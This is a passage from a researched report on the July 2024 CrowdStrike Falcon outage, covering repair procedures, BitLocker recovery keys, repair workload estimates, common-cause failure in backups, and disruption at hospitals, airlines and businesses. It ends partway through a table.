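To break the loop, someone had to start Windows without the sensor. Safe mode makes this possible because it loads only a basic set of drivers. Microsoft's *KB5042421*, a repair guide for PCs, sets out the procedure in 12 steps, which come down to five:

1. Hold the power button for ten seconds to switch the computer off, then turn it on again.
2. Open the recovery menu and choose safe mode.
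3. Enter the disk's recovery key if the computer asks for it, and sign in.
4. Find the folder where Falcon keeps its channel files and delete every file whose name starts with "C-00000291".
5. Restart.

After that, the sensor had no faulty rule to read, and the computer could stay on long enough to download the corrected file. The repair was not difficult for a technician who had the key and was at the computer.

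### Encryption keys

Many organisations encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that prevents a thief from reading the files on a stolen laptop. When the computer starts normally, a security chip unlocks the disk automatically. If someone starts it another way, such as from a recovery menu or a USB drive, BitLocker may require a 48-digit recovery key that is different for each computer.

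Organisations often store these keys in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and computers, which runs on Windows servers. If those servers also ran Falcon, they could be stuck in the same boot loop, leaving administrators unable to look up the keys for other machines. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that the outage had made some organisations' keys inaccessible. Associate Professor Nguyen, a Windows security researcher at the University of Adelaide, said in the university's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) that many administrators had no access to their keys.

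An organisation whose recovery keys were stored on crashed directory servers had to repair those servers first, and for that it needed a copy of the servers' own keys stored elsewhere. Recovery was easier for organisations that had also stored keys in Microsoft's cloud, because an employee could sign in on a phone and read the key.

The consultancy S-RM (2024) ranked an encrypted computer with no available key as the worst case, and warned that businesses might have to rebuild many systems. But administrators were already sharing a workaround on social media on 19 July, and CrowdStrike published a similar method the next day, calling it experimental. The user skipped the request for the key and changed a setting so that Windows would start in safe mode. The security chip then unlocked the disk as usual.

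Pascal Gujer, a security researcher, tested the method and told TechTarget that it worked and left the encryption intact, since the user still had to sign in. Some organisations also require a PIN when a computer starts, and the method did not help users who didn't know their PIN.

The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) concluded that the outage had exposed a general weakness in Windows: Microsoft's own tools had no built-in support for recovering computers with BitLocker-protected disks. Microsoft later added a remote repair feature to Windows.

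### Kiosks, home laptops and virtual machines

Krebs on Security (2024) published photographs of blue error screens at the airports in San Jose and Denver. A departure display may hang from a ceiling with no keyboard attached, and a check-in kiosk's computer may be behind a locked panel, so a technician could spend longer reaching the computer than repairing it.

Some devices had no usable USB port or had security settings that blocked USB drives. For these, Microsoft (2024) suggested starting the computer over the local network. This required a specially prepared machine on the same part of the network, and a cable connection was preferable. If this was impossible too, the organisation might have to erase the disk and reinstall Windows.

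People who worked from home had the computer but not the means to repair it. CrowdStrike made a video to guide them through the steps, but an employee might also need the recovery key and an administrator's password, which companies usually keep from ordinary users. TechSpot reported that the accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia considered reading keys to its staff over the phone but thought it too risky.

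Virtual machines, which are computers that software simulates on a larger physical one, were much easier to repair. An administrator could disconnect a virtual machine's disk from anywhere, attach it to a healthy machine, delete the faulty file and put the disk back, all without starting the broken machine. *Recovery options for Azure Virtual Machines (VM) affected by CrowdStrike Falcon agent* (Ghai, 2024) gives three commands that did this on Microsoft's cloud service, so an administrator could repair many machines with a script. Customers could also restore a backup from before 04:09 UTC, though they would lose any changes made after the backup.

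Cable (2024) reports in *Windows resiliency* that Microsoft, after thousands of calls with affected organisations, found that virtual and cloud systems had been among the quickest to recover. Microsoft sells cloud services and had a reason to say so, but the repair procedure makes the finding easy to believe.

### Tools and helpers

Microsoft released a repair tool on Saturday, 20 July. A technician copied it to a USB drive, started the crashed computer from the drive, and let a script delete the faulty file. By the next day the tool offered two methods. One needed no administrator account, but it needed the recovery key if BitLocker was on. The other used safe mode and often needed no key, but it required signing in with an administrator account. Both methods still required someone to go to the computer.

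CrowdStrike offered a similar tool. According to its *Building Falcon Windows Host Recovery ISOs 1.1* (2024), a customer could include a list of its recovery keys, which the tool would enter automatically. This saved a lot of typing, but anyone who found a lost drive with that list on it would have had the keys to all those computers.

Grant Thornton Australia, which had hundreds of crashed PCs and more than 100 crashed servers, found a faster way to enter the BitLocker recovery keys. Rob Woltz, a systems engineer there, remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard. The firm's IT team wrote a script that displayed each key as a barcode and bought scanners for about 55 Australian dollars each. Repairing each PC then took three to five minutes, compared with 20 minutes for a server repaired by hand.

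From 22 July, CrowdStrike also had an automated repair method. It added the faulty file to its cloud's list of known harmful files, so that a sensor that contacted the cloud before crashing could presumably disable the file. CrowdStrike applied this to most customers on 23 July and said it could repair computers with a strong network connection. If the method had been available on the first day, it might have saved many visits to individual computers, but by the fifth day the most urgent repairs were probably over.

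Criminals exploited the demand for repair instructions. CrowdStrike warned on 22 July about a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software, so administrators also had to check that each repair tool was genuine.

Microsoft initially said it was sending hundreds of engineers and experts to work with customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Says 8.5 Million Windows Devices Impacted by CrowdStrike Incident* (2024). By 25 July, Cable wrote, Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock. CrowdStrike sent its own staff and brought in partner companies.

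### How quickly the sensors came back

More than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online by 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 July, and CrowdStrike's count reached about 99 percent five days later.

Both percentages include computers that never crashed, but SC Media's *CrowdStrike CEO says 97% of Windows systems back online* reported that 97 percent of the affected computers were running again. That would be right only if every Windows computer with Falcon had crashed. Otherwise, the missing 3 percent of sensors would be a larger share of the crashed computers:

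share of crashed computers still offline = share of sensors missing × all Windows sensors ÷ crashed computers

CrowdStrike's recovery updates do not give the total number of Windows sensors, so the table shows the result for three possible totals. Each result is based on Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million crashed computers and the assumption that every missing sensor was on one of them.

| Total Windows sensors | Crashed computers still offline when 97 percent of sensors were online | When 99 percent were online |
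|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | 255,000 (3 percent) | 85,000 (1 percent) |
| 17 million | 510,000 (6 percent) | 170,000 (2 percent) |
| 34 million | 1,020,000 (12 percent) | 340,000 (4 percent) |

The figure for 29 July is particularly hard to interpret because the gap was no larger than the normal weekly variation of about 1 percent. Every crashed computer might have been back online by then, or a few hundred thousand might still have been offline. The count could also miss a crashed computer that the customer had replaced with a new one running Falcon. CrowdStrike's updates give no percentage for the first five days, when customers probably did most of the repairs.

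An online sensor shows only that Windows has started and the sensor can reach CrowdStrike's cloud. A check-in terminal could be online while its booking system was still down or staff were still entering records they had kept on paper. Delta Air Lines, for instance, said its operations returned to normal only on 25 July, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*.

### How much work the repairs took

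If each of the 8.5 million computers took 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs took about 2.1 million hours:

8,500,000 computers × 0.25 hours = 2,125,000 hours

The repair time comes to about 1,060 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. Microsoft's 5,000 support engineers would each have needed 425 hours, or more than ten 40-hour weeks, to do it all. The customers' own staff and contractors must have done most of the repairs.

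The estimate assumes that every affected computer needed a manual repair and that each technician worked on one at a time. It also assumes 15 minutes per repair, which is between Grant Thornton's times for PCs and servers. Those 15 minutes must cover finding the key, getting to the computer and deleting the file. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Total work |
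|---|---|
| 15 minutes for every computer | 2.1 million hours |
| Half recover without a technician, 15 minutes for the others | 1.1 million hours |
| 4 minutes for every computer | 0.6 million hours |
| 15 minutes for 95 percent, 4 hours for the other 5 percent | 3.7 million hours |

Successful restarts, scripts for virtual machines and barcode scanners all reduce the total repair time. A technician who moves between ten computers as they restart also spends less time on each. But a few difficult cases can outweigh these savings. If one computer in 20 takes four hours, because someone has to drive to it or reinstall Windows, the total rises by about 75 percent. The true figure could easily be half or twice the basic estimate.

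An organisation's wait depended on how many technicians it had. Suppose a company had 10,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians. At 15 minutes per computer, each technician would need 125 hours, or more than ten 12-hour shifts. At four minutes, each would need about 33 hours, or just under three shifts.

These totals exclude the time lost by people who could not use their computers. An employee who waited two working days for a 15-minute repair could lose up to 16 hours of work.

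## Why a fault in under one percent of Windows computers stopped so many services

CrowdStrike sells Falcon mainly to organisations, and its customers included most of the largest companies in the United States, so the 8.5 million computers that crashed were not a random sample of all Windows machines. If they had been, fewer than one in a hundred airport terminals and hospital workstations would have failed.

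### Where the crashed computers were

The research firm Gartner put CrowdStrike's share of its market at about 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Another research firm, IDC, put it at 17.7 percent, according to SC Magazine (2023). Although neither share is close to a monopoly, CrowdStrike said it worked with 298 of the 500 largest American companies by revenue (the Fortune 500), or about 60 percent. Smaller companies were much less exposed. The insurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance, according to Fortune (2024).

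CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, so the average customer had about 350 crashed computers. Delta had roughly 100 times as many. Its lawyer put the number at 37,000, while its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. According to Michigan Public (2024), Bastian also said that Delta relied on CrowdStrike and Microsoft more heavily than any other airline.

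Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against technology outages, estimated that the outage disrupted 124 of the 499 companies it examined for *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), including all six airlines. CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* reports Parametrix's estimates as 43 percent of retailers and wholesalers and 67 percent of health companies and banks, though Axios puts the second figure at roughly 75 percent. Even if all 124 companies were CrowdStrike customers, more than half of the 298 customers avoided a disruption large enough for Parametrix to count. Some of them may have run Falcon mostly on Linux, which the update did not affect.

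Within a company, Falcon could be on almost every kind of Windows machine. An intruder can enter a network through a single unprotected computer, so security teams try to protect them all, including servers, check-in desks and clinical workstations. Most business programs run only where someone needs them, so a fault in payroll software stops only the payroll. A fault in Falcon could disable payroll, check-in desks and the computers of the staff who would normally make repairs.

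A flight also needs several systems working at once, and the failure of one can stop it from flying. Koenig (2024), in *Delta still hasn’t totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*, reported that the outage hit check-in and the calculations of each aircraft's weight and balance. In *The CrowdStrike IT Outage Carries Lessons for Regulators* (Walsh, 2024), the head of the airline association IATA adds booking, baggage and crew scheduling.

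Koenig found that Southwest and Alaska Airlines, which did not use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations. They shared airports with the airlines that did use it, which suggests that most of the cancellations came from the airlines' own crashed computers. Some airline problems that night had a different cause. Aviacionline's *Airline Systems Down* (2024) reports that a failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud on 18 July had already disabled reservations and check-in at Frontier, Sun Country and several other airlines.

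### Why the backups failed too

About 60 percent of Delta's most important applications, including backups, depended on Windows and CrowdStrike, according to a letter from its lawyer that Fortune (2024) reported. Organisations usually make a backup server as similar as possible to the main one, so that staff can switch between them easily. The backup also needs protection from attackers, so it runs the same security software. Backup servers set up this way therefore received the same faulty file as the main servers on 19 July.

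Most pairs of servers are neither fully independent nor certain to fail together. Engineers often describe the cases in between with a number called beta (β), the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. If p is the chance that one server is down on a given day, then:

chance that both are down = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared causes, which stop both servers. The squared term covers separate breakdowns that happen to fall on the same day.

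Suppose two servers are each down one day in 100. If their failures are independent, both are down on the same day with probability 0.0001, or about once in 27 years. If a tenth of each server's failures have a cause that takes down both, the probability rises to 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is about once in two and a half years. Joint failures are then about 11 times as common, even though each server is as reliable as before.

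| Share of failures with a common cause | Two servers, both down | Three servers, all down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 day in 5,050 | 1 day in 9,900 |
| 10 percent | 1 day in 925 | 1 day in 999 |
| 50 percent | 1 day in 199 | 1 day in 200 |
| All | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |

When a tenth of server failures have a shared cause, adding a third server barely helps. An organisation would gain far more by reducing that share to 1 percent, which it might do by running a different security product on the backup server or by delaying updates to that server.

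An organisation can't easily know its own beta, because shared failures can be years apart. A backup may take over successfully after ten separate breakdowns of the main server and still crash along with it the first time both receive a bad update.

### Organisations that stopped because a supplier did

Some organisations lost services even though none of their computers had Falcon. About 60 percent of general practices (family doctors' offices) in England use a system called EMIS Web for patient records, appointments and prescriptions. ITV News reported in *Thousands of GP surgeries in England hit by global IT outage* (2024) that around 3,700 practices might be affected.

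The problem was probably on EMIS's servers rather than in thousands of separate offices. EMIS blamed a third-party issue affecting organisations worldwide. Digital Health News' *Global IT outage disrupting NHS ’caused by antivirus software’* (2024) quotes a Microsoft official as saying that the CrowdStrike fault was affecting Windows virtual machines.

The loss of EMIS then disabled services that still worked. According to Pulse's *EMIS and electronic prescriptions affected amid global IT outage*, a doctor in Surrey switched off Accurx, a patient messaging program, because it was not safe to use without EMIS. Health officials in Kent had an online consultation service switched off for every practice in their area. Pharmacies had trouble retrieving prescriptions, and the outage affected a third of drug deliveries to pharmacies in England, according to The Independent's *Third of England’s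 pharmacy drug supplies hit by global IT outage*. Practices that used SystmOne, from the rival supplier TPP, could work normally.

Parametrix's data allow a rough estimate of how often software suppliers passed on the failure. Parametrix monitors more than 6,000 software and IT companies. On a normal working day, about 300 of them report an interruption, and 18 percent of those, or about 54, call it critical. On 19 July, 700 reported an interruption, and 39 percent of those, or about 273, called it critical. The increase equals roughly 3.7 percent of the monitored companies.

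For a business with n such suppliers, the chance that at least one had an extra critical interruption is:

1 − (1 − 0.037)ⁿ

The chance that at least one supplier had a critical interruption is 17 percent with five suppliers and about half with 20. These figures depend on the suppliers being independent and reporting their interruptions accurately, and a critical interruption at one supplier might not stop the whole business. Still, a business that depended on many suppliers could easily have been affected even if it had never bought anything from CrowdStrike.

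The outage also disrupted some organizations indirectly, through services they depended on. *CrowdStrike and digital ecosystem transitivity* (Desouza, Watson and Xie, 2024) gives the example of the New York Blood Center, which had to switch to emergency ground transport because airlines had cancelled so many flights. A blood bank could not have found this weakness by checking its own software.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reported in *CrowdStrike outage* that some affected firms also provided services to other regulated firms, which increased the disruption. Firms that had mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, quickly understood their exposure.

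*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two attacks with a similar structure. In 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer product, and reached more than 2,500 organisations. In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processed a large share of American health transactions, halted insurance claims and pharmacy processing for weeks. The work recommends software bills of materials, which list a program's components so that an organisation can quickly check whether it uses a faulty one. Such a list for EMIS Web might not have included Falcon, because Falcon is a separate program that runs alongside EMIS Web on the supplier's servers. A customer would also have needed to know how the supplier ran its computers.

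### Why so many organisations had the same weakness

One explanation is that markets reward efficiency more than resilience. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, argue that spare systems and careful releases cost money now, but their benefit appears only when something fails. A supplier also pays only a fraction of the total cost of a failure, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

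This explanation fits CrowdStrike better than it fits the customers. Delta put its cost at about $500 million, so it had a strong reason to avoid the outage, and it had paid for backups. The backups failed because they were too similar to the main systems. Raghavan and Schneier also write that a gradual release is much more expensive and can take months to do properly for complex software. That may be true of a new operating system, but it isn't true of adding a short first stage to the release of a detection rule.

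*How to build a sovereign network?* (2025) explains that network operators favour one or two manufacturers because the equipment works together more easily and is cheaper in bulk. An organisation that buys from one supplier notices such advantages every day, while failures of a whole manufacturer are rare, so the choice may look right for years.

CrowdStrike's later customer numbers offer some support for Raghavan and Schneier's view that the market punishes such failures only lightly. According to a company profile on the SC Awards Europe site, 62 percent of Fortune 500 companies were CrowdStrike customers in its 2026 financial year, slightly more than before the outage. However, the profile reads like CrowdStrike's own award entry, and customers may have stayed because they still thought Falcon was the best protection available.

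Compliance rules are another possible cause. The USENIX article argues that certification requirements have created a captive market for CrowdStrike and a few competitors. A company can satisfy an auditor by installing a ready-made product. Dividing the network into separate zones might protect it better, but demonstrating that separation to an auditor takes much more work.

Such products accumulate because protective measures are easier to add than to remove, as Dekker (2025) explains in *Uncertainty in Security*. Nobody can prove that a computer system is secure, so nobody can disprove a warning that removing a measure will make the system less secure. Dekker notes that a widely used American security framework has grown from about 400 measures to about 1,200.

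Compliance rules help explain why so many important computers had powerful security software, but not why it was so often CrowdStrike's, because the rules usually require a type of product rather than a brand. If compliance were the main cause of the disruption, heavily regulated industries should have suffered most. Health companies and banks did have higher rates of disruption than retailers in Parametrix's analysis, but they may also have more Windows computers. Software companies often need security certificates too, yet the outage disrupted only 21 percent of those in the Fortune 500, which Axios attributes to their use of Linux.

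Desouza and colleagues emphasise the chains of dependence between organisations. They compare the outage with one at the Australian telecommunications company Optus in November 2023, when a faulty software upgrade at an internet exchange in North America led to about 500 train services being cancelled in Melbourne. They also compare it with the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, when other firms could not work out how much they stood to lose. They propose that companies report what they depend on, as banks report financial commitments.

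Chains of dependence explain much of the trouble at English general practices but little of the difference between Delta and Southwest, which came mainly from the airlines' own computers. Reporting dependencies would help organisations find hidden links, but Delta presumably knew that it used CrowdStrike. It would have needed to check whether its backups could survive a faulty update.

### The argument about software monoculture

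Two decades earlier, security researchers made a related argument in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, like a region where every farmer grows the same crop. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so one computer worm could attack almost every machine. They also pointed out that spare computers protect against random faults but are of little use when an attack can reach the spares too.

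Geer and his co-authors proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The report's publisher was an industry association that had warned about Microsoft's monopoly during the antitrust case. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after co-writing it, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

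The CrowdStrike outage supports the point about spare computers, but the fault didn't spread like the attacks that worried Geer and colleagues, in which a worm moves from one computer to the next. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file from a central source, so it could reach every online customer even if their computers had no contact with one another.

A limit of 50 percent might also have done little in July 2024, because CrowdStrike's market share was far below that. A mix of operating systems helps only if the computers that keep running can do the work of those that fail. An airline with half its computers on Windows and half on Linux still stops if it needs both halves to operate a flight.

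Microsoft has added a form of diversity to Windows. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the location of code in memory to protect against worms and viruses, making it harder for attackers to reuse one attack on many machines. This would not have stopped the CrowdStrike crashes, because the sensor tried to read a 21st value wherever its code was in memory.

Critics of diversity point first to its cost. In a mailing-list reply to the 2003 debate, Weimer (2003) preferred that companies spend enough to look after a uniform set of computers, since many had done nothing to protect theirs. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) calls for urgent action to increase diversity but accepts that it can require extra maintenance and support. It suggests varying only a system's main components as a cheaper option.

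A mixed system can also have more faults, because staff have to learn two products and may make mistakes with both. If using different products in the two-server model reduced the shared part of failures from 10 percent to 1 percent, each server would have to be down nearly 3 days in 100, instead of 1, for joint failures to be as common as they were with one product. Diversity can therefore be worthwhile for a service with a true backup even if it makes each server somewhat less reliable, but for a computer without a backup, the extra faults only reduce reliability.

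Different products may still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programmers working separately on the same task made mistakes that coincided more often than chance would predict. A later study found a similar problem in programs written by AI coding agents. A change to Windows could also crash two different security products if both run in the Windows kernel.

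A shared product may also prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose a faulty update stops a company for two days once every ten years, an average of 0.2 days a year, and a successful attack would stop it for 20 days. Switching to a product that never had a faulty update would increase the company's average downtime if it raised the yearly chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. But this calculation covers only one company, and a fault in a shared product can stop many at once. A hospital that closes for two days can usually send patients to other hospitals, but not if those hospitals are closed too.

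The USENIX article therefore raises the question of whether all the hospitals in a region should use the same software. Each hospital could run one product, avoiding the cost of two, while its neighbours used different ones. But no hospital can arrange this alone, because the protection depends on what the others buy.

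## What the outage did to hospitals, airlines and company finances

About a third of the American hospitals that one research team was monitoring showed signs of disruption on 19 July 2024. Delta cancelled flights for five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner. The best-known cost estimate, $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, comes from a model rather than company accounts.

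### Hospitals

A team at the University of California San Diego was already scanning hospital networks when the outage began. It was developing a way to detect ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, so it had two weeks of earlier data for comparison. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of scan of hospitals that used Epic, a common system for electronic health records.

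Every three hours, the team sent signals to each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many answered. It recorded a disruption if the count was at least two standard deviations (a measure of how much a number usually varies) away from the hospital's normal level over the previous two weeks. Every two and a half hours, the team also contacted the connection points where outside programs can request data from a hospital's health records, and counted any that did not answer as down until they answered again.

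The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 percent. The address scans alone identified 460 of them, the records scans alone identified 206, and both methods identified only 93. About 74 hospitals would have appeared in both groups by chance if the two methods had flagged hospitals independently. The methods may have detected failures in different parts of a hospital's network. The 299 hospitals that the records scans identified were clustered in only 52 organisations.

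Some of the 759 disruptions may have been unrelated to CrowdStrike, because the scans could not show whether a computer that did not respond ran Falcon. This is unlikely to matter much for the records connections, where the team recorded 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day before the outage and 10.5 a day after it.

The paper gives no similar baseline for the address scans. If a hospital's count followed a bell curve, it would fall at least two standard deviations below normal in about 2.3 percent of scans. One round of scans covering 2,232 hospitals would then produce about 51 false alarms, and several rounds would produce more. The scans flagged 553 hospitals, so most of the disruptions were probably real, but perhaps not all.

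The San Diego team may also have counted hospitals affected by the Azure cloud failure in the central United States on 18 July, if that failure was still disrupting them on 19 July. Parametrix counted 419 technology companies with service interruptions on 18 July, over 100 more than usual.

The team also identified 1,098 disrupted services. Four researchers tried to work out what each one did by visiting its web address, searching for it online or reading the code of its login page. They classed 239 services, or 22 percent, as patient-facing. Another 169 helped run hospitals, for example by scheduling staff, and 58 supported research. The rest, more than half, were either irrelevant to patient care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

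The patient-facing group included systems for viewing scans, staff portals for health records, fetal monitoring systems, and websites where patients book appointments or read test results. The figure of 239 is a poor measure of how much danger patients were in because it includes both fetal monitoring systems, whose loss during labor could be dangerous within minutes, and booking pages, whose loss for a few hours is usually an inconvenience.

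About 58 percent of the disruptions ended within six hours, and about 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours. Tully and colleagues describe these groups as 321 and 43 services, but the percentages match a total of 553, the number of hospitals that the address scans flagged, not the 1,098 services. The records connections were down for a median of 5.1 hours, and for between 2.5 and 8.1 hours at the middle half of organisations. These times are approximate because the scans were hours apart.

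No hospital confirmed the findings. Staff may have had another way to reach health records when the outside connection was down, and a hospital could have had serious problems that were not visible from the public internet. The team found cloud services and systems behind firewalls especially hard to measure, so hospitals with simpler networks may be overrepresented.

An outside scan could miss much of the disruption at a hospital group such as ECU Health, which has nine hospitals in rural North Carolina. Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025) report in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* that the group's roughly 14,500 devices had 8,647 crashes on 19 July. They treat this as 60 percent of devices, although some computers may have been counted more than once. Most of the computers recovered after a restart, but staff had to repair 729 by hand and reinstall the software on about 250.

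ECU Health's records system kept running throughout the outage, but nurses and doctors at crashed workstations could not open it, and many could not see X-ray images or laboratory results. A scan of the records connection might have found nothing wrong.

Dennis and colleagues work at ECU Health and took part in the response. They write that late laboratory results added to delays in diagnosis and treatment, but also that the hospitals continued "operations as usual". Both could be true if the delays were short and staff did not have to close departments or send patients elsewhere, but the paper gives no figures for the delays.

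Neither study measured whether patients waited longer, received the wrong medication or died because of the outage. Earlier research has linked the unplanned loss of clinical systems to a higher risk of medical error, so some harm is plausible. To measure it, researchers would need to use hospitals' own records to compare waiting times, medication errors and deaths on 19 July with those on similar Fridays. They would need records from many hospitals, because serious errors are too rare to study using a few hours of data from one.

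### Why Delta took longer than other airlines

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and disrupted the plans of 1.3 to 1.4 million passengers. United cancelled about 1,500 flights, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), and took about three days to recover. American was largely back to normal by the evening of 19 July.

Delta cancelled more than 1,200 flights on Friday, 19 July, and more than 1,200 again on Monday, 22 July, even though its technicians had been repairing computers in the meantime. More than four-fifths of its outage cancellations came after the first day, so most affected passengers lost their flights because Delta could not get its schedule working again.

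Delta's main difficulty was assigning crews. On the morning of 19 July, Delta, United and American stopped their planes from taking off, while those already in the air flew on. Many pilots and flight attendants then missed their next flight or were in the wrong city for it. Delta uses a program to track its crews and match them with flights. Rahul Samant, Delta's chief information officer, said the program was running again by about 11 a.m. that day, but it had so many changes to process that it could not catch up.

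A program in this position can take days to recover even if it works at full speed, because new changes keep arriving:

hours to clear the backlog = changes waiting ÷ (changes processed per hour − new changes per hour)

Suppose 10,000 changes are waiting and the program can process 1,000 an hour. If 500 new ones arrive each hour, clearing the backlog takes 20 hours, but if 900 arrive each hour, it takes 100 hours, or more than four days. Each cancelled flight also creates more changes, since its plane and crew will not be where the next day's schedule needs them.

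A flight also cannot leave without its full crew. If it needs six people and each has a 95 percent chance of being at the gate, all six will be there only 74 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the chance falls to 26 percent. At Delta, pilots and attendants who reached the gate sometimes waited so long for their colleagues that they ran out of legal working hours. The airline then had to cancel a flight it had already delayed several times.

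Delta blamed its slow recovery on the size of the initial failure, given how heavily it relied on Windows and CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's outdated technology. CrowdStrike also said that Delta had turned down several offers of help, which Delta said came too late. Delta and CrowdStrike are suing each other, so both have money at stake in who is blamed.

Samant's timeline partly favors CrowdStrike and Microsoft, because if the crew program was running again within half a day, the time needed to repair it cannot explain four more days of cancellations. But Delta may have had a larger backlog than United or American because more of its systems had failed. Its crew program may also have been unable to process changes fast enough. To tell how much each factor contributed, an investigator would need to know how many computers crashed at each airline and how quickly each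 airline's crew program could process changes.

Southwest had a similar breakdown after a winter storm in December 2022. It cancelled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days, while other airlines recovered in a couple of days, according to ABC News' *US is investigating Delta's flight cancellations and faltering response*. The storm and the faulty software update both left crews and planes in the wrong places, which makes it more likely that an airline's ability to rebuild its schedule matters as much as the cause of the disruption.

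The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation on 23 July 2024 into how Delta was treating its passengers. It decided in November 2025 to close the case without seeking a penalty, and the decision became public on 15 June 2026, according to Shepardson's *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026). A spokesperson said Delta's passengers had received prompt refunds, adequate help with baggage and appropriate assistance for disabilities. The department also directed Delta to give customers adequate service, including timely notice of their right to a refund.

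The investigation's closure is only limited evidence that Delta treated its passengers well. The department had reported a high volume of complaints in 2024. AJC reported that the department explained the closure partly by citing President Trump's instruction that enforcement should serve the public interest. Shepardson notes that the department was also reversing penalties against other airlines, including $11 million of Southwest's settlement over the 2022 breakdown. The investigation concerned customer service, so its closure does not settle the argument about Delta's technology.

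Bastian, Delta's chief executive, attributed the airline's $500 million loss to $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, such as hotels and compensation. The airline also saved about $50 million in fuel on the cancelled flights. The loss works out to roughly $71,000 for each cancelled flight, or $385 for each disrupted passenger if there were 1.3 million of them.

### Banks and other businesses

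The outage seems to have caused little trouble for customers of British banks and other financial firms. The firms' regulator, the FCA, reported "varying degrees of operational impact" on firms but minimal harm to consumers. It found that no part of the financial sector had suffered more than the others. Reuters' *UK finance firms told to beef up buffers against CrowdStrike-like events* (2024) dates these findings to 31 October 2024.

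The FCA talked to firms during the outage and after they restored their services. It did not publish the number of firms, the length of their disruptions or an estimate of losses, or explain how it judged harm to consumers. It found that affected firms varied widely in how quickly and completely they reported problems. If the firms in the most trouble were also slow to report it, the regulator may have had an incomplete picture, at least at first.

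Link, which runs Britain's cash machine network, reported a spike in withdrawals that morning, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*. People may have found that a shop could not take their card, or withdrawn money as a precaution after hearing the news. The spike suggests that many cash machines were still working.

In August 2024, the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and Bitkom, an association of technology companies, commissioned an online survey of companies that the outage had affected in some way. Their press release gives the number of companies as 331 in its main text and 311 in its note on methods. The organisers said the survey was not representative, so it can show what happened to some of the affected companies but not what share of German companies the outage affected.

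About 62 percent of the companies were affected directly, for example because their own computers crashed, and 48 percent indirectly, through a supplier, customer or partner, with some affected both ways. At the directly affected companies, the outage hit an average of 32 percent of PCs and laptops and 51 percent of servers. Servers may have been hit harder because they usually run all night, while many office computers in Germany were still off when CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 7:27 a.m. local time.

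Almost half of the companies, 48 percent, had to stop operating for a time. For most of these it was a partial stop. In charts of the results, Bitkom (2024) separates the 7 percent of companies that stopped completely from the 41 percent that stopped in part. The average stop lasted 10 hours, but a few long ones raised the average:

| How long operations stopped | Share of companies that stopped |
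|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 13 percent |
| 4 to 5 hours | 31 percent |
| 6 to 12 hours | 30 percent |
| 13 to 24 hours | 8 percent |
| 25 to 48 hours | 4 percent |
| 49 hours or more | 2 percent |
| No answer | 11 percent |

Companies usually resumed work well before they had finished the repairs. Those directly affected took an average of two days to fix everything, and a fifth had problems for three days or more. About 40 percent said the outage harmed their dealings with customers, for example because they could not provide a service. Nearly three-quarters made the repairs themselves, while 9 percent had help from CrowdStrike and 4 percent from Microsoft.

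The surveyed companies reported spending an average of 422 person-hours on repairs, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for one employee. If the average CrowdStrike customer had 350 crashed computers and each took 15 minutes to fix, the repairs would have taken only about 88 hours. Large companies may have raised the survey's average, and companies may have counted meetings, planning and checks as well as repairs. The true average could also be quite different because 43 percent of companies could not or would not give a figure.

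### How Parametrix arrived at $5.4 billion

Parametrix estimated the cost of the outage using its monitoring of technology companies, records of past cloud performance and its experience of business losses. It first estimated which Fortune 500 companies the outage had disrupted, leaving out Microsoft because of its role in the event. It then used its own financial model to estimate these companies' losses in each sector.

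The Parametrix report lists the affected companies' annual revenue next to their losses, but does not give the formula that connects them. A simple formula would multiply a company's revenue per hour by the length of the disruption and by the share of its business that stopped. The result depends heavily on that share. A retailer whose tills fail for six hours may lose almost all its sales for those hours, while a manufacturer whose office computers fail may keep producing goods. Some sales may also be delayed rather than lost, because customers may come back the next day.

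Claims Journal reported Parametrix's results by sector:

| Sector | Estimated loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
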